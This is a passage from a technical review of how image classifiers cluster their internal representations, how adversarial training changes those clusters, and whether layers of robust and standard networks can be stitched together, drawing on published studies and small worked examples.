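Papers often illustrate clusters with t-SNE, a method that Laurens van der Maaten and Geoffrey Hinton introduced in 2008 for drawing high-dimensional data in a plane. It starts by turning the distances from each point $x_i$ into neighbour probabilities:

$$p_{j|i} = \frac{\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_j\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}{\sum_{k\neq i}\exp(-\lVert x_i-x_k\rVert^2/2\sigma_i^2)}$$

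The method sets the width $\sigma_i$ separately for each point so that every point has about the same effective number of neighbours. It then arranges the points in the plane so that their neighbour probabilities there match the original ones as closely as possible.

Because each point has its own width $\sigma_i$, a t-SNE plot cannot show how tight a cluster is. Suppose two classes are far apart and one of them shrinks to a tenth of its size. Its variance drops by a factor of 100, but each width $\sigma_i$ in that class also shrinks to a tenth, so the probabilities and the plot stay the same. Moving the two classes further apart has almost no effect either, since the probabilities between them were already close to zero. So the plot shows neither of the quantities that V compares. With few neighbours, t-SNE can also break one continuous cloud into separate clusters.

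It is better to measure clustering in the original space, as V and the NC1 ratio do directly. Histograms of distances within and between classes, like those of Goldfeld and colleagues, also show how much the two overlap. Nearest-mean accuracy on test images shows whether the clusters also hold for new data. All of these measures need a comparison with the raw inputs or an untrained network, because images of the same digit are already somewhat closer together in pixel space.

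### Original classes inside merged ones

Under exact collapse, a representation would contain only the class label. In *Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (2023) tested how close real networks come to this by hiding labels from them. They merged CIFAR10's ten classes into five pairs without regard to meaning, so that airplanes and dogs, for example, shared a label. They then trained a ResNet-18 on the five labels until the standard measures indicated collapse into five clusters.

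The original classes could still be told apart within the clusters. Even after 1,000 passes through the data, the representations of two airplanes were still closer together on average than those of an airplane and a dog. The representations had formed ten clusters early in training and only later drew together into five.

To find out how much of the original labelling could be recovered, Yang and colleagues split each merged class into two groups without using the original labels. They reduced its representations to two dimensions with t-SNE and divided the result with k-means. They then trained a linear probe on the full representations, with the ten groups as labels. The probe scored over 93% on the original ten-class test set, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. Using t-SNE is harmless here because the probe is scored against true labels, not by how a plot looks. The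 score did benefit from knowing in advance that each merged class had two parts, and from using the best assignment of groups to class names.

The original classes can remain separable even when the merged classes have very little spread. Suppose one merged class consists of original classes at (0, 0.1) and (0, −0.1), and another of original classes at (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1). V for the merged classes is only 0.0001, which looks like near-complete collapse. But a probe that uses the second coordinate perfectly separates the original classes within each merged class, and an affine map that multiplies this coordinate by 100 puts them 20 apart, while the centers of the merged classes are still 10 apart.

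Input structure also shows in the representations when a single class is split across several labels. Yang and colleagues randomly split each CIFAR10 class into two labels, and at the end of training the two halves of a class were still closer to each other than to other classes. This departs from the simplex arrangement, in which all pairs of class means are equally far apart.

The effect appeared in ResNet and DenseNet networks but not in VGG networks, and its strength depended on the learning rate and weight decay. It was also weaker when the merged classes resembled each other. When the CIFAR100 classes were merged into their 20 official groups, bicycles and motorcycles mixed together but stayed apart from buses and trains. The evidence for this comparison is t-SNE plots, so it is less reliable than the CIFAR10 result.

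In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) studied the same question on a larger scale and without t-SNE. They used BREEDS, a set of ImageNet classes arranged into a hierarchy by visual similarity. All three of their datasets have more than 60,000 images, and one has 13 superclasses with four subclasses each. They trained networks on the superclass labels only. Within each superclass, they then grouped the representations of validation images by repeatedly merging the closest clusters, and compared the groups with the true subclasses. Their main score, adjusted mutual information, is about 0 for chance agreement and 1 for a perfect match.

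With the natural hierarchy, the scores were low but above zero at every layer. When Nguyen and Kornblith assigned the subclasses to superclasses at random, the scores rose substantially, most near the end of the network. This is probably because a network can recognise a natural superclass by features its members share, but has to learn each subclass of a random superclass separately. The 93% from merged CIFAR10 classes is therefore probably close to a best case. With ordinary labels, whose members look alike, much less of the finer structure may form separate clusters.

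Subclass clusters generally became clearer with depth, but less steadily than the accuracy of linear probes for the same subclasses rose. Vision transformers had less distinct subclass clusters than ResNets with similar accuracy.

### Differences between collapsed networks

Exchanging layers involves two networks, so it matters whether both keep the same structure inside their clusters. Nguyen and Kornblith found that separate training runs of the same network matched the true subclasses about equally well but often grouped individual images differently.

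Truong and Phan (2026), in *Beyond Coordinate Gauge*, looked for such differences in networks that had collapsed. They trained five fully connected networks with five hidden layers on MNIST, differing only in their random seed, until the NC1 measure was below 0.01. The representations were close to low-dimensional. In the three networks they checked, the effective number of dimensions, which counts directions in proportion to the variance they carry, was between 7.6 and 7.8, compared with K − 1 = 9 dimensions for the simplex arrangement of ten classes. It was already between 7 and 8 before the collapse phase of training, which mostly removed weak variation in other directions.

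They then fitted a rotation between each pair of networks' penultimate representations and applied each network's final classifier to the other's rotated representations. In stitching terms, this is direct matching at the penultimate layer, with the stitching layer limited to a rotation and a shift. On held-out images, the class scores had a relative error of between 12% and 19%, depending on the pair.

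These errors differed systematically from one end model to another. For each pair, Truong and Phan averaged the class scores over the images of each digit, which gave a 10 × 10 table. They made one set of tables from 1,000 images and a second set from another 1,000, then tried to identify the end model behind each table in the second set by finding its closest match in the first. This worked for all 20 ordered pairs, while guessing would be right a quarter of the time. Matching on only the accuracy for each digit did no better than guessing.

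Collapse in the front model makes this result less surprising. All images of a digit then have nearly the same representation, so a fixed classifier gives nearly the same average scores on any sample of images. Even a small consistent difference between classifiers is enough to identify which one produced a table. The differences were small, and until Truong and Phan subtracted the average table for each front model, the closest wrong match was at most about 0.011 further away than the right one, on a scale where 0 means that two tables are proportional and 1 that they are unrelated.

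The study also covers only one architecture, one easy dataset and five networks. Five networks allow only 120 ways to reassign the names, so the p-value of 0.0083, or 1/120, is the lowest the test could have given. Truong and Phan didn't move structure from one network to another and then continue training, so they cannot say whether these differences would persist or have any effect.

Some of the remaining variation inside a cluster is not well organised. *Topological Neural Collapse* split the examples of each class into random halves and measured how strongly neurons correlated with one another in each half. The correlation patterns of the two halves differed more and more as the clusters tightened. In the last hidden layer, the difference ended at 14 to 242 times its initial value, depending on the dataset. Part of this increase came from inactive neurons. By the end of training, between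 24% and 56% of the neurons in that layer had zero output for every example of a given class. On three of the four datasets, most of the increase remained after correcting for these neurons.

### Many classes, or none

Language models predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. This is formally classification with one class per token, but most conditions for collapse are missing. The smallest version of GPT-2 has 50,257 tokens but only 768 dimensions, far too few for a simplex arrangement. The same text can also have several correct continuations, so examples of different classes can have exactly the same representation, and training cannot separate them.

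Language models can still move towards collapse. Robert Wu and Vardan Papyan trained models of different sizes for *Linguistic Collapse* (2024), and found that several properties of collapse developed with scale and were associated with better generalisation. However, the constant rate of separation from layer to layer may not carry over to language models. Hangfeng He and Weijie Su did not find it in BERT, an earlier language model. They suggest that this is because BERT's layers build features of single tokens, whereas their measure requires features of whole sentences.

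Regression networks predict continuous numbers, so they have no classes, but *Deep Neural Regression Collapse* reports a similar pattern in several layers before the output, where the representations lie in a subspace with the same dimension as the target. A network that predicts three numbers would therefore keep about three dimensions in those layers, with the examples spread out by target value rather than clustered.

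## What does adversarial training change about the clusters?

Adversarial training alters the images a network learns from but keeps their labels, so it should produce clusters for the same reason as ordinary training. The averaging argument for tight classes also applies to altered examples, so all altered images of cats have the same representation at the minimum of the training loss.

The argument is less direct for the original images, because the usual recipe updates the weights on the altered copies only. But S also includes making no change at all, so the loss on the original never exceeds the worst-case loss:

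$$L(\theta,\,x,\,y)\;\le\;\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)$$

A low loss still allows some spread within a class. In adversarial training, the attack alters each training image differently on each pass through the data, because the weights have changed since the last pass, and training pulls the representations of all these copies towards the class mean. To bring them close to the mean, the network must keep its representation nearly constant around each training image, so the original's representation ends up near the mean too.

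All this assumes that the network can be that flat. The unconstrained features model of Zhu and colleagues contains no images, so we need experiments to find out how hard it is for a network to map an image and its altered copies to the same point.

### Attacks move images from one cluster to another

In *On the Robustness of Neural Collapse and the Neural Collapse of Robustness*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2023) trained VGG and ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR10, CIFAR100 and ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet. They trained each network for 400 passes through the data and repeated every setting three times. In the main experiments, the attacker could change each pixel value by up to 8/255.

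The standard networks collapsed on ordinary training images, as expected. Random noise of the same size as the attack hardly affected the measurements. The attack cut accuracy to 0%. When Su and colleagues grouped the attacked images by their true labels, the classes neither clustered tightly nor formed a simplex.

Much of the structure reappeared when Su and colleagues grouped the images by the wrong label the network had given them. The images misclassified as dogs, for example, had a mean that pointed in nearly the same direction as the mean of real dogs. The angles between such pairs of means were on the order of 11 degrees, whereas the means of two different classes in a ten-class simplex are 96 degrees apart. They call this cluster leaping. An attack only has to raise the loss for the true class, so it could also succeed by leaving a representation between several clusters.

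The attack moved images into some wrong classes far more often than others, which distorts any measure that assumes balanced classes. Su and colleagues therefore also ran an attack that pushed every image of class i towards class i + 1, and it always succeeded. The means of the resulting groups were separated by equal angles, as in a simplex, but had unequal lengths, and the images within each group remained scattered.

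A small example shows why tight clusters can be so easy to leave. Suppose an image consists of two numbers, u and v. Images of class A have u = −1 and v = −0.01, and images of class B have u = 1 and v = 0.01. The first network represents an image as 100v, and the second represents it as u. On ordinary images, both networks put class A at −1 and class B at 1, so V is 0 for each network and the CKA between them is 1. Now suppose an attacker can change each number by up to 0.02. Raising v from −0.01 to 0.01 moves an image of class A in the first network from −1 to 1, the mean of class B. In the second network, the attacker can move it only from −1 to −0.98.

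Clustering on ordinary images is therefore no evidence of robustness. *CÆNL* (2026) draws the same conclusion from these experiments. Papyan and colleagues had originally said that collapse helps networks resist attacks.

The attack disrupts the clusters mostly in the later layers. In the early layers of standard networks, perturbed images were as tightly grouped by true class as ordinary ones. Assigning each perturbed image to the nearest class mean at an early layer classified about 40% of them correctly, although the complete network got all of them wrong.

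### Adversarial training keeps perturbed images in their clusters

Su and colleagues then trained networks adversarially until the networks labelled every training image correctly, with and without the attack. These networks showed neural collapse on both ordinary and perturbed images. The perturbed images stayed somewhat more scattered around their class means, but the angle between the perturbed and ordinary class means vanished, so both sets of images shared one simplex arrangement. Choosing the nearest class mean then labelled the perturbed training images correctly.

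The two sets of means moved apart before they came together. Early in training, the network labels few images correctly, so the attack has few correct predictions to change. As accuracy rises and clusters form, the attack starts moving images out of them, until the network learns to resist it.

Robust networks also form their clusters more gradually. The spread within classes fell steadily with depth in both kinds of network, but more slowly in the robust ones.

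Tight clusters are not necessary for robustness, however. TRADES, another leading method of robust training, minimises

$$\mathrm{CE}(f(x),\,y)\;+\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(f(x)\,\Vert\,f(\tilde x)\big)$$

where $\tilde x$ is the perturbed image and KL measures how far its predicted probabilities differ from those for the original. Su and colleagues set β to 6. Both terms approached zero during training, but the collapse measures stayed about ten times higher than under ordinary adversarial training, and the class means did not approach a simplex.

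The free-features argument does not predict this result. If perturbed images can have any representation, each can match its original, which makes the second term zero. That leaves ordinary cross-entropy, which is minimized by collapse. The actual result may differ because the second term compares each perturbed image only with its own original, so it doesn't draw different images of a class together. Su and colleagues did not test this explanation.

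### The clusters are looser on new images

On test images, Su and colleagues found less collapse under robust training than under standard training. Perturbed test images no longer formed a simplex, and the networks labelled fewer than 40% of them correctly. The accuracies that Cianfarani, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Robust Learning through the Lens of Representation Similarities*, report for a large ResNet on CIFAR10 show how big the gap can be:

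| Network | Ordinary, training | Ordinary, test | Perturbed, training | Perturbed, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 100.0% | 94.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Robust | 100.0% | 87.6% | 98.2% | 44.2% |

The robust network is flat around its training images but not around many new images. Cianfarani and colleagues traced the problem mainly to the later layers. After about 30 passes through the data, the loss on perturbed validation images began to rise while the training loss kept falling. From then on, the later layers changed a great deal and the early layers hardly changed. The tightest clusters of perturbed training images thus form when the network is already overfitting.

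Robust accuracy measures only whether an attacked image ends up with the wrong label. Ismalej, Cloninger and Mishne (2026), in *Representational Geometry as a Diagnostic for Adversarial Robustness*, also measured how far the attack moved each image's penultimate representation, relative to the typical distance between two ordinary images. They trained 48 small fully connected networks on 1,000 MNIST images, using three single-step attacks. When each network faced the attack it had trained on, the defences that lost less accuracy had representations that moved further.

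Most of this conflict seems to come from the attacks. The fast gradient sign attack moves every pixel by the full allowance. The attack behind the seemingly most robust network moves only the most sensitive pixel that far and the others less. At the same nominal strength, an undefended network lost 23.2 percentage points of accuracy to the sign attack and 5.5 to the weaker one. When all the networks face the sign attack at its highest strength, the two measures give the same order:

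| Network | Accuracy lost (points) | Relative movement |
|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.6 | 0.414 |
| Trained on the weaker attack | 72.1 | 0.300 |
| Trained on the sign attack | 32.6 | 0.206 |

Movement and accuracy loss are still not interchangeable, because training on the weaker attack reduced movement by more than a quarter but prevented less than a sixth of the accuracy loss. Ismalej and colleagues measured movement after compressing the representations to three dimensions, so the exact values depend partly on the compression.

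### Robust networks group similar classes

*Clustering Effect of (Linearized) Adversarial Robust Models* (Bai, Yan and colleagues, 2021) found that similar classes lie close together in robust networks. This differs from a simplex, where every pair of classes is equally far apart, so cats would be no closer to dogs than to trucks.

They looked first at a simplified version of each network. They kept the trained weights, removed the activation functions and batch normalisation, and replaced max pooling with average pooling. What remains is an affine function of the image, so the gradient of a class score with respect to the pixels is the same for every image. One backward pass per class gives a weight vector $W_i$, which shows how strongly each pixel raises the score for class i. Bai and colleagues then computed the cosine between every pair of these vectors:

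$$C_{ij}=\frac{W_i^\top W_j}{\lVert W_i\rVert\,\lVert W_j\rVert}$$

In a robust VGG-16 trained on CIFAR10, the cosines were close to +1 among the four vehicles (airplane, automobile, ship and truck) and among the six animals, and close to −1 between a vehicle and an animal. All ten vectors therefore lay almost along a single line, and the linear part of the network did little more than separate vehicles from animals. Standard networks showed no such clear grouping. Bai and colleagues found similar grouping in robust ResNet-18 networks on STL10 and on subsets of CIFAR100 and TinyImageNet.

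Bai and colleagues analysed a linearised version of the network that classifies images, and they justify this simplification only by intuition. As a check, they trained a standard model and a robust model that were linear from the start. The robust model showed the same grouping, though neither model was accurate. The standard model scored 39.5% on ordinary CIFAR10 images and 4.4% under attack, while the robust model scored 29.2% and 20.8%.

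For a linear model, we can work out why an attack favours such groups. If the attacker may change each pixel by up to ε, the smallest gap that can remain between the scores for classes i and j is

$$(W_i-W_j)^\top x\;-\;\varepsilon\,\lVert W_i-W_j\rVert_1$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_1$ adds up the absolute values of the entries, and we leave out the constant terms. A CIFAR10 image has 3,072 pixel values. If the weights for two classes differ by 0.01 at each of them, an attacker with ε = 8/255 can reduce the gap by 0.96. A distinction between cats and dogs that normally gives a gap of 0.5 is then worse than useless, while a distinction between animals and vehicles with a gap of 3 survives. Robust training has reason to keep the second distinction and make the weights for cats and dogs more alike.

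Bai and colleagues found the same groups in the full networks. The mean features of two animal classes, or two vehicle classes, were closer together relative to the distance between the groups in a robust ResNet-18 than in a standard one. Consistent with this grouping, attacks on the robust network often changed its prediction from one animal to another, but almost never from a vehicle to an animal.

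This grouping is compatible with the simplex that Su and colleagues found. The simplex appeared on training images after 400 passes through the data, while Bai and colleagues stopped after 200. Even when the training images form a perfect simplex, confusion between similar classes can produce a hierarchy among new images. Suppose every two class means are 1 apart, and 30% of new cat images land on the dog mean, 30% of new dog images land on the cat mean, and the rest land on their own class mean. The average positions of the new cats and dogs are then only 0.4 apart, while the average position of the new cats is still 0.89 from the truck mean.

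Bai and colleagues also added a training penalty that made the class scores within each group more alike. After the last training pass, accuracy under AutoAttack, a combination of several strong attacks, was 43.2% with the penalty and 41.9% without it. With standard training, the penalty raised ordinary accuracy from 92.8% to 93.5%, so its benefit is not specific to robustness.

### How robust and standard networks differ layer by layer

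Robust and standard networks can therefore both have tight clusters on ordinary training images but differ in how they respond to small changes, how quickly their clusters form with depth, and which classes they place close together. Cianfarani and colleagues looked for further differences by computing CKA between all pairs of layers. They used wide ResNets on CIFAR10 and ResNet-50s on ImageNette and ImageWoof, a subset of ImageNet containing dog breeds.

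In a standard network, the layers form blocks, with similar representations within each block and different ones outside it. Cianfarani and colleagues found that these blocks almost disappeared in adversarially trained networks, where even layers far apart had similar representations. The blocks faded gradually as the attacks used in training got stronger, and making the network ten times wider did little to restore them. The researchers interpret this as a lack of specialisation, perhaps because the harder task uses more of the network's capacity.

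CKA between a robust and a standard network of the same architecture was very low. If both networks had collapsed perfectly, their penultimate layers would have the same pattern of similarities between images, and their CKA would be 1. The low scores must therefore come from spread within classes, unevenly placed class means, or layers where clusters have not yet formed. An affine stitching layer could undo some of these differences, such as stretching.

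They also compared each layer's representations of ordinary and perturbed images. In standard networks, the attack hardly changed the representations in up to the first third of the layers, but CKA similarity between the two sets fell almost to zero by the last layer. In robust networks, CKA stayed high until about the last ten layers.

Images perturbed to fool one network often fool others, but this depends on how the networks were trained. On CIFAR10, standard networks classified at most 15% of images correctly when the images were perturbed to fool another standard network, but a standard network classified 79% correctly when they were perturbed to fool the widest robust network, which had the same architecture. The two kinds of network evidently respond to different changes in an image, as the networks that used u and v did.

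### Do robust networks resemble one another more?

Ordinary images can make two networks look more alike than they are. *a better index of similarity*, a blog post by Haydn Jones, gives the example of one network that detects cats by their ears and another that detects them by their tails. Most photographs of cats show both, so the two networks respond to the same photographs and CKA is high.

In *If You've Trained One You've Trained Them All* (2022), Jones, Springer and colleagues used image inversion to separate such features. They took a seed image from one class and a target image from another, then adjusted the seed's pixels by gradient descent until its representation in one network closely matched the target's. This adds the features that the network uses and leaves the rest of the seed largely unchanged.

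In the example with u and v, suppose a seed from class B is at (1, 0.01) and a target from class A is at (−1, −0.01). The first network uses only v, so inversion changes the seed to (1, −0.01). The first network then represents the changed seed exactly as it represents the target, but the second network, which uses only u, still places it in class B. Comparing the networks on inverted images therefore shows a difference that doesn't appear on ordinary images.

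Jones and colleagues compared nine architectures trained on ImageNet. On ordinary images, CKA averaged 0.67 across pairs of networks. On inverted images it was much lower, but it rose as the networks became more robust. They proposed that networks of any architecture learn similar features if training forces them to be robust, which modifies the universality hypothesis. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues, who independently developed nearly the same method, found in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) that adversarial training made the penultimate layers of different architectures much more alike on CIFAR10.

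The similarity between robust and standard networks depended on which network produced the inverted images. This could happen if standard networks use both kinds of feature. A standard network that uses u and v would respond to a change in u made by inverting a robust network, but a robust network would not respond to a change in v. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) found in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* that slightly robust networks share features with a wider range of networks than very robust ones do.

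A different measure also supports the idea that robust networks converge. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) examined nine robust ImageNet networks and measured how closely the decisions decoded from their representations match. Networks with similar adversarial training but different architectures scored 0.69 on average, and their representations differed from those of standard networks.

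Klabunde, Caspari and Lemmerich (2025), in *Revisiting the Relation Between Robustness and Universality*, tested the hypothesis more widely. They used ImageNet, a 100-class subset of it and CIFAR10, with four to seven architectures per dataset. Here ε limits the overall length of the change to an image, not the change to each pixel. It took the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 1 and 3, except that they stopped at 1 on CIFAR10 because its images are smaller. They compared only networks with the same ε and the same training data, using CKA and three other measures of similarity at the penultimate layer:

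- Orthogonal Procrustes rotates one representation onto the other and measures the remaining distance.
- Jaccard similarity takes each image's ten nearest neighbours in both networks and divides the number they share by the number that appear in either list.
- Representation topology divergence compares topological features, such as how the points connect into groups.

On ordinary ImageNet images, all four similarity measures increased with robustness. On the other two datasets, only Jaccard similarity correlated significantly with robustness for ordinary images. For inverted images, similarity rose with robustness on all three datasets. Robust training therefore seems to make networks rely on more similar features, but this doesn't always make their representations of ordinary images more alike.

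### Similar representations with different classifiers

Klabunde and colleagues found that as ImageNet networks became more robust, pairs of them chose the same class for a smaller share of ordinary images, although we would expect networks with such similar representations to give similar answers.

Part of this fall comes from lower accuracy, since two networks that are both wrong can predict different classes. Between the lowest and highest robustness levels, accuracy dropped from 75.8% to 62.8% for ResNet-50 and from 77.0% to 66.9% for a wider version. At those accuracies, the two standard networks could agree on anywhere from 53% to 99% of images, and the two robust ones on 30% to 96%. Klabunde and colleagues note that agreement rose relative to the possible range. But it stayed well below the upper limit, so lower accuracy did not force the robust networks to disagree as often as they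 did.

They next checked whether the networks disagreed on the images they represented differently. For the most robust ImageNet networks, three of the four measures gave slightly higher similarity on images where the networks disagreed. Only Jaccard similarity was lower, by less than one neighbour out of ten. The representations did not explain the disagreement, so the final classifiers were the remaining explanation.

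To test these, Klabunde and colleagues removed the classifiers from the most robust networks and trained new linear probes on the frozen representations for 30 passes through ImageNet. The probes were less accurate than the original classifiers, which would normally lower agreement, but the probes agreed with one another more often than the original classifiers of either the robust or the standard networks did. The only exceptions were pairs that included the weak ResNet-18 probe.

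Loose clusters can explain how this is possible. Suppose two networks have the same one-dimensional representation, with class A around 0 and class B around 10. One classifier puts its boundary at 4 and the other at 6. If every image lies within 3 of its class mean, the classifiers always agree. If a fifth of the images lie between 4 and 6, the classifiers disagree on that fifth, even though any measure of representational similarity gives a perfect score. Under full neural collapse, the class means determine the directions of the classifier's rows, and the choice of boundary hardly matters. Robust networks that label only 53% to 70% of ordinary ImageNet validation images correctly are far from full collapse on new images.

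Klabunde and colleagues suggest that the original classifiers disagree because the representations beneath them converge late, which leaves the classifiers too little time to converge as well. But some of the probes' extra agreement might come from their shared training data. All the probes learned from the same ordinary images with the same recipe, while each original classifier learned from images perturbed to fool its own network. Since the probes were compared only with original classifiers, we cannot tell whether new probes on standard networks would agree just as much.

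In both cases, replacing a single linear layer removed much of the disagreement. Stitching two networks at the penultimate layer allows the same correction, because task loss matching there amounts to training a new linear probe.

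## Can the last layers of one network replace those of another?

The last layers of one image classifier can usually replace those of another with little loss of plain accuracy, as long as a fitted affine map joins the two parts. Robust accuracy is harder to preserve, and whether it is preserved depends on which network supplies the first layers and where the networks are cut.

### The first exchanges

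In *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, Lenc and Vedaldi (2014) replaced the first layers of AlexNet, an image classifier with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. They tried replacements from three networks of similar design, one trained on ImageNet like AlexNet, one on Places (photographs of scenes), and one on both. They fitted the stitching layer by task loss matching on ImageNet and measured how often the stitched network's top answer was wrong. AlexNet's own top answer was wrong 43% of the time.

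| Cut after | Front model trained on ImageNet | On both | On Places |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolution 1 | 43% | 43% | 43% |
| Convolution 2 | 46% | 46% | 47% |
| Convolution 3 | 46% | 47% | 50% |
| Convolution 4 | 46% | 49% | 54% |
| Convolution 5 | 50% | 52% | 65% |

Here, swapping layers got harder with depth, which seems to contradict the idea that late layers are the easiest to swap. For the Places network, this is probably because it never had to separate ImageNet's classes, but even the ImageNet network lost seven points at the fifth cut. All five cuts come before the fully connected layers, though. In the small MNIST network that Goldfeld and colleagues examined, the fully connected layers separated the classes, so AlexNet's classes may not have clustered much by its fifth convolution.

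Two groups took up the method in 2021. Csiszárik and colleagues joined pairs of networks with the same architecture and training data but different random starting weights. With task loss matching, stitched ResNet-20s on CIFAR10 came close to the end model's accuracy at most layers. Accuracy was lowest when the networks were joined after the first convolution, at 80% of the end model's. Wider networks did better. Direct matching did much worse than task loss matching, and accuracy collapsed at several layers.

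Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, measured a stitching penalty, which is the stitched network's error minus the end model's. For CIFAR10 networks trained from different random initializations, the penalty was at most about three percentage points at any layer. When the front model had learned its features from ImageNet images without labels and the end model had been trained with labels, the penalty was at most five points.

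Bansal and colleagues used an untrained front model as a control. The penalty was high, especially at late cuts, so the stitching layer could not learn the task by itself. Another front model was trained only to tell animals from objects. The first half of its layers worked as well as those of an ordinary ten-class network, but its later layers did not. A late exchange evidently works only if the front model still separates the classes that the end model predicts.

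A better front model could also improve the end model. When the front model had trained on 25,000 images and the end model on 10,000, the stitched network was more accurate than the end model alone. Bansal and colleagues suggested studying adversarially trained networks next, and Balogh and Jelasity did so two years later.

### The robust and standard networks, and how to read a stitching plot

In their main experiments, Balogh and Jelasity used four ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR10. They trained the two standard networks, N1 and N2, themselves. The two robust networks, R1 and R2, came from earlier publications that used more elaborate methods than plain adversarial training.

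| Network | Plain accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| R1 (robust) | 84.6% | 56.7% |
| R2 (robust) | 80.2% | 52.1% |
| N1 (standard) | 90.7% | 0% |
| N2 (standard) | 93.7% | 0% |

They measured robust accuracy with a shortened version of AutoAttack, which runs two gradient-based attacks of 20 steps each. The full version lowers the figures for R1 and R2 by only about one more point.

A ResNet-18 has eight residual blocks, so there are eight places to cut. The stitching layer goes after a block has added its input back to its output, and both networks are always cut at the same place. Balogh and Jelasity started each stitching layer from random weights, trained it for 30 passes through the data, and repeated each experiment three times.

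Later cuts are less demanding than earlier ones. After the eighth block, only an activation function, an averaging step and the linear classifier remain, so stitching there is close to training a linear probe. The stitching layer is also larger at later cuts. A standard ResNet-18 has 64 channels in its first two blocks and 512 in its last two, so the stitching layer has more than 60 times as many parameters at the last cut as at the first. These extra parameters could partly explain why late layers are easier to exchange.

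Balogh and Jelasity present their results in stitching plots. The horizontal axis shows how many blocks come from the front model, from none at the far left (the complete end model) to all at the far right (the complete front model). The vertical axis shows accuracy, with one curve for plain accuracy and one for robust accuracy. Each curve has a shaded band marking the range between the two donors' accuracies. If a point is inside or above its band, the stitched network does at least as well as the weaker donor.

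When R1 is the front model and N1 is the end model, the robust accuracy curve has to climb from 0% at the left to 56.7% at the right. If it stays at zero until the last point, the standard network's layers destroy robustness wherever they appear. If it is already high at position 6, the last two blocks of the standard network can replace those of the robust network.

### Fitting the stitching layer on ordinary images

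Balogh and Jelasity first trained the stitching layer on unaltered images, using task loss matching. The stitched network's accuracy on such images stayed high wherever the two networks were joined and whichever kind of network supplied the first layers. It was between the accuracies of the two original networks, except when both were robust, in which case it was higher than either.

Robust accuracy behaved differently in each combination:

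- With a standard front model and a robust end model, it disappeared after the first few blocks.
- With a robust front model and a standard end model, it survived when the cut came in the last layers.
- With two robust networks, it also survived only at late cuts. At cuts in the first half of the network it was lost, although every block on both sides came from a robust network.

To find out whether the two robust networks were incompatible, Balogh and Jelasity stitched a robust network to itself. The identity map would restore the original network exactly, but training moved away from it. At almost every cut, the stitched network had higher plain accuracy than the original and much lower robust accuracy. Starting the stitching layer at the identity instead of at random weights gave similar results.

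A single affine layer is thus enough to trade robustness for accuracy, with all the other weights frozen. This could happen if the robust network still carries fragile features but gives them little weight. Suppose one neuron holds a feature that identifies 85% of images correctly and that no attacker can change. Another neuron, which the later layers almost ignore, holds a feature that identifies 95% correctly but that an attacker can always flip. Multiplying the second neuron's output by a large number cuts robust accuracy to zero, but training on ordinary images favors this change because it raises accuracy on them to 95%.

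When robustness disappears after this kind of fitting, we can't conclude that the two representations are incompatible. The stitching layer wasn't trained to preserve robustness, and a different map might preserve it.

### Fitting it on attacked images

Balogh and Jelasity therefore trained the stitching layer adversarially. Writing $F_\theta$ for the stitched network, where θ now stands for the parameters of the stitching layer alone, the objective is

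$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[(1-\alpha)\,L(F_\theta(x),\,y)\;+\;\alpha\,\max_{\delta\in S} L(F_\theta(x+\delta),\,y)\Big]$$

The attack runs through the whole stitched network and takes ten steps per image. The stitching layer is trained only on attacked images when α = 1, and on ordinary and attacked images with equal weight when α = 0.5. The table lists the outcome for each pairing.

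| Front model, end model | Early cuts | Late cuts |
|---|---|---|
| Robust, robust | Keeps plain and robust accuracy | Keeps both |
| Standard, standard | α = 1: names one class for most images. α = 0.5: does not recover plain accuracy | α = 1: names one class for most images. α = 0.5: keeps plain accuracy, almost no robustness |
| Standard, robust | Keeps plain accuracy and some robustness | α = 1: names one class for most images. α = 0.5: keeps plain accuracy, no robustness |
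| Robust, standard | α = 1: names one class for most images. α = 0.5: recovers part of the plain accuracy | Keeps robustness; plain accuracy is better with α = 0.5 |

Two robust networks were compatible. The results for α = 1 and α = 0.5 were nearly identical, perhaps because attacked images produce larger losses and dominate the training at both values. Even stitching a robust network to itself shifted the balance slightly from robustness towards accuracy on unattacked images. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that their simple adversarial training may undo part of what the more elaborate original methods achieved.

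Joining two standard networks with one affine layer cannot make them robust, and with α = 1 the stitched network gave most images the same label. A network that gives every image the same label scores 10% on CIFAR10, even under attack, because each of the ten classes makes up a tenth of the test set and no attack can change an answer that doesn't depend on the image. To detect this, Balogh and Jelasity recorded the share of test images that received the most common label, which should be about one tenth but was far higher. Without this check, 10% robust accuracy might look like an improvement on the donors' 0%.

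A rough calculation shows why α makes such a difference. Suppose the stitched network gives the correct class of an ordinary image a probability p and divides the rest equally among the other nine. The attack always succeeds, so on an attacked image some wrong class gets p and the correct class gets (1 − p)/9. The training loss is then

$$-(1-\alpha)\ln p\;-\;\alpha\,\ln\frac{1-p}{9}$$

With α = 1, only the second term counts, and it falls as p falls. The lowest useful value is p = 0.1, where all ten classes are equally likely and the loss is ln 10, or about 2.30, so the best strategy is to stop distinguishing between images. With α = 0.5, the loss is lowest at p = 0.5, where it is 1.79. A classifier that is accurate but not very confident now does better than one that always gives the same answer, although the attack still succeeds every time.

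This matches the results at late cuts, but at early cuts the stitched networks did not recover plain accuracy even with α = 0.5. Balogh and Jelasity infer that a map with good plain accuracy is a local optimum of the adversarial objective only when the cut is near the output.

When the front of a standard network was joined to the end of a robust one, the earliest cuts kept plain accuracy and some robustness. The first few layers of the standard network must therefore carry features that an attack cannot easily change. This agrees with the finding by Cianfarani and colleagues that attacks barely alter the early representations of standard networks. When the cut was in the middle of the network or later, the pair behaved like two standard networks.

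With a robust front model and a standard end model, the first half of the plot again resembled the plot for two standard networks. The results reversed in the second half, where the last few layers of the standard network could replace those of the robust one and the stitched network remained robust, even though the standard network on its own had a robust accuracy of 0%.

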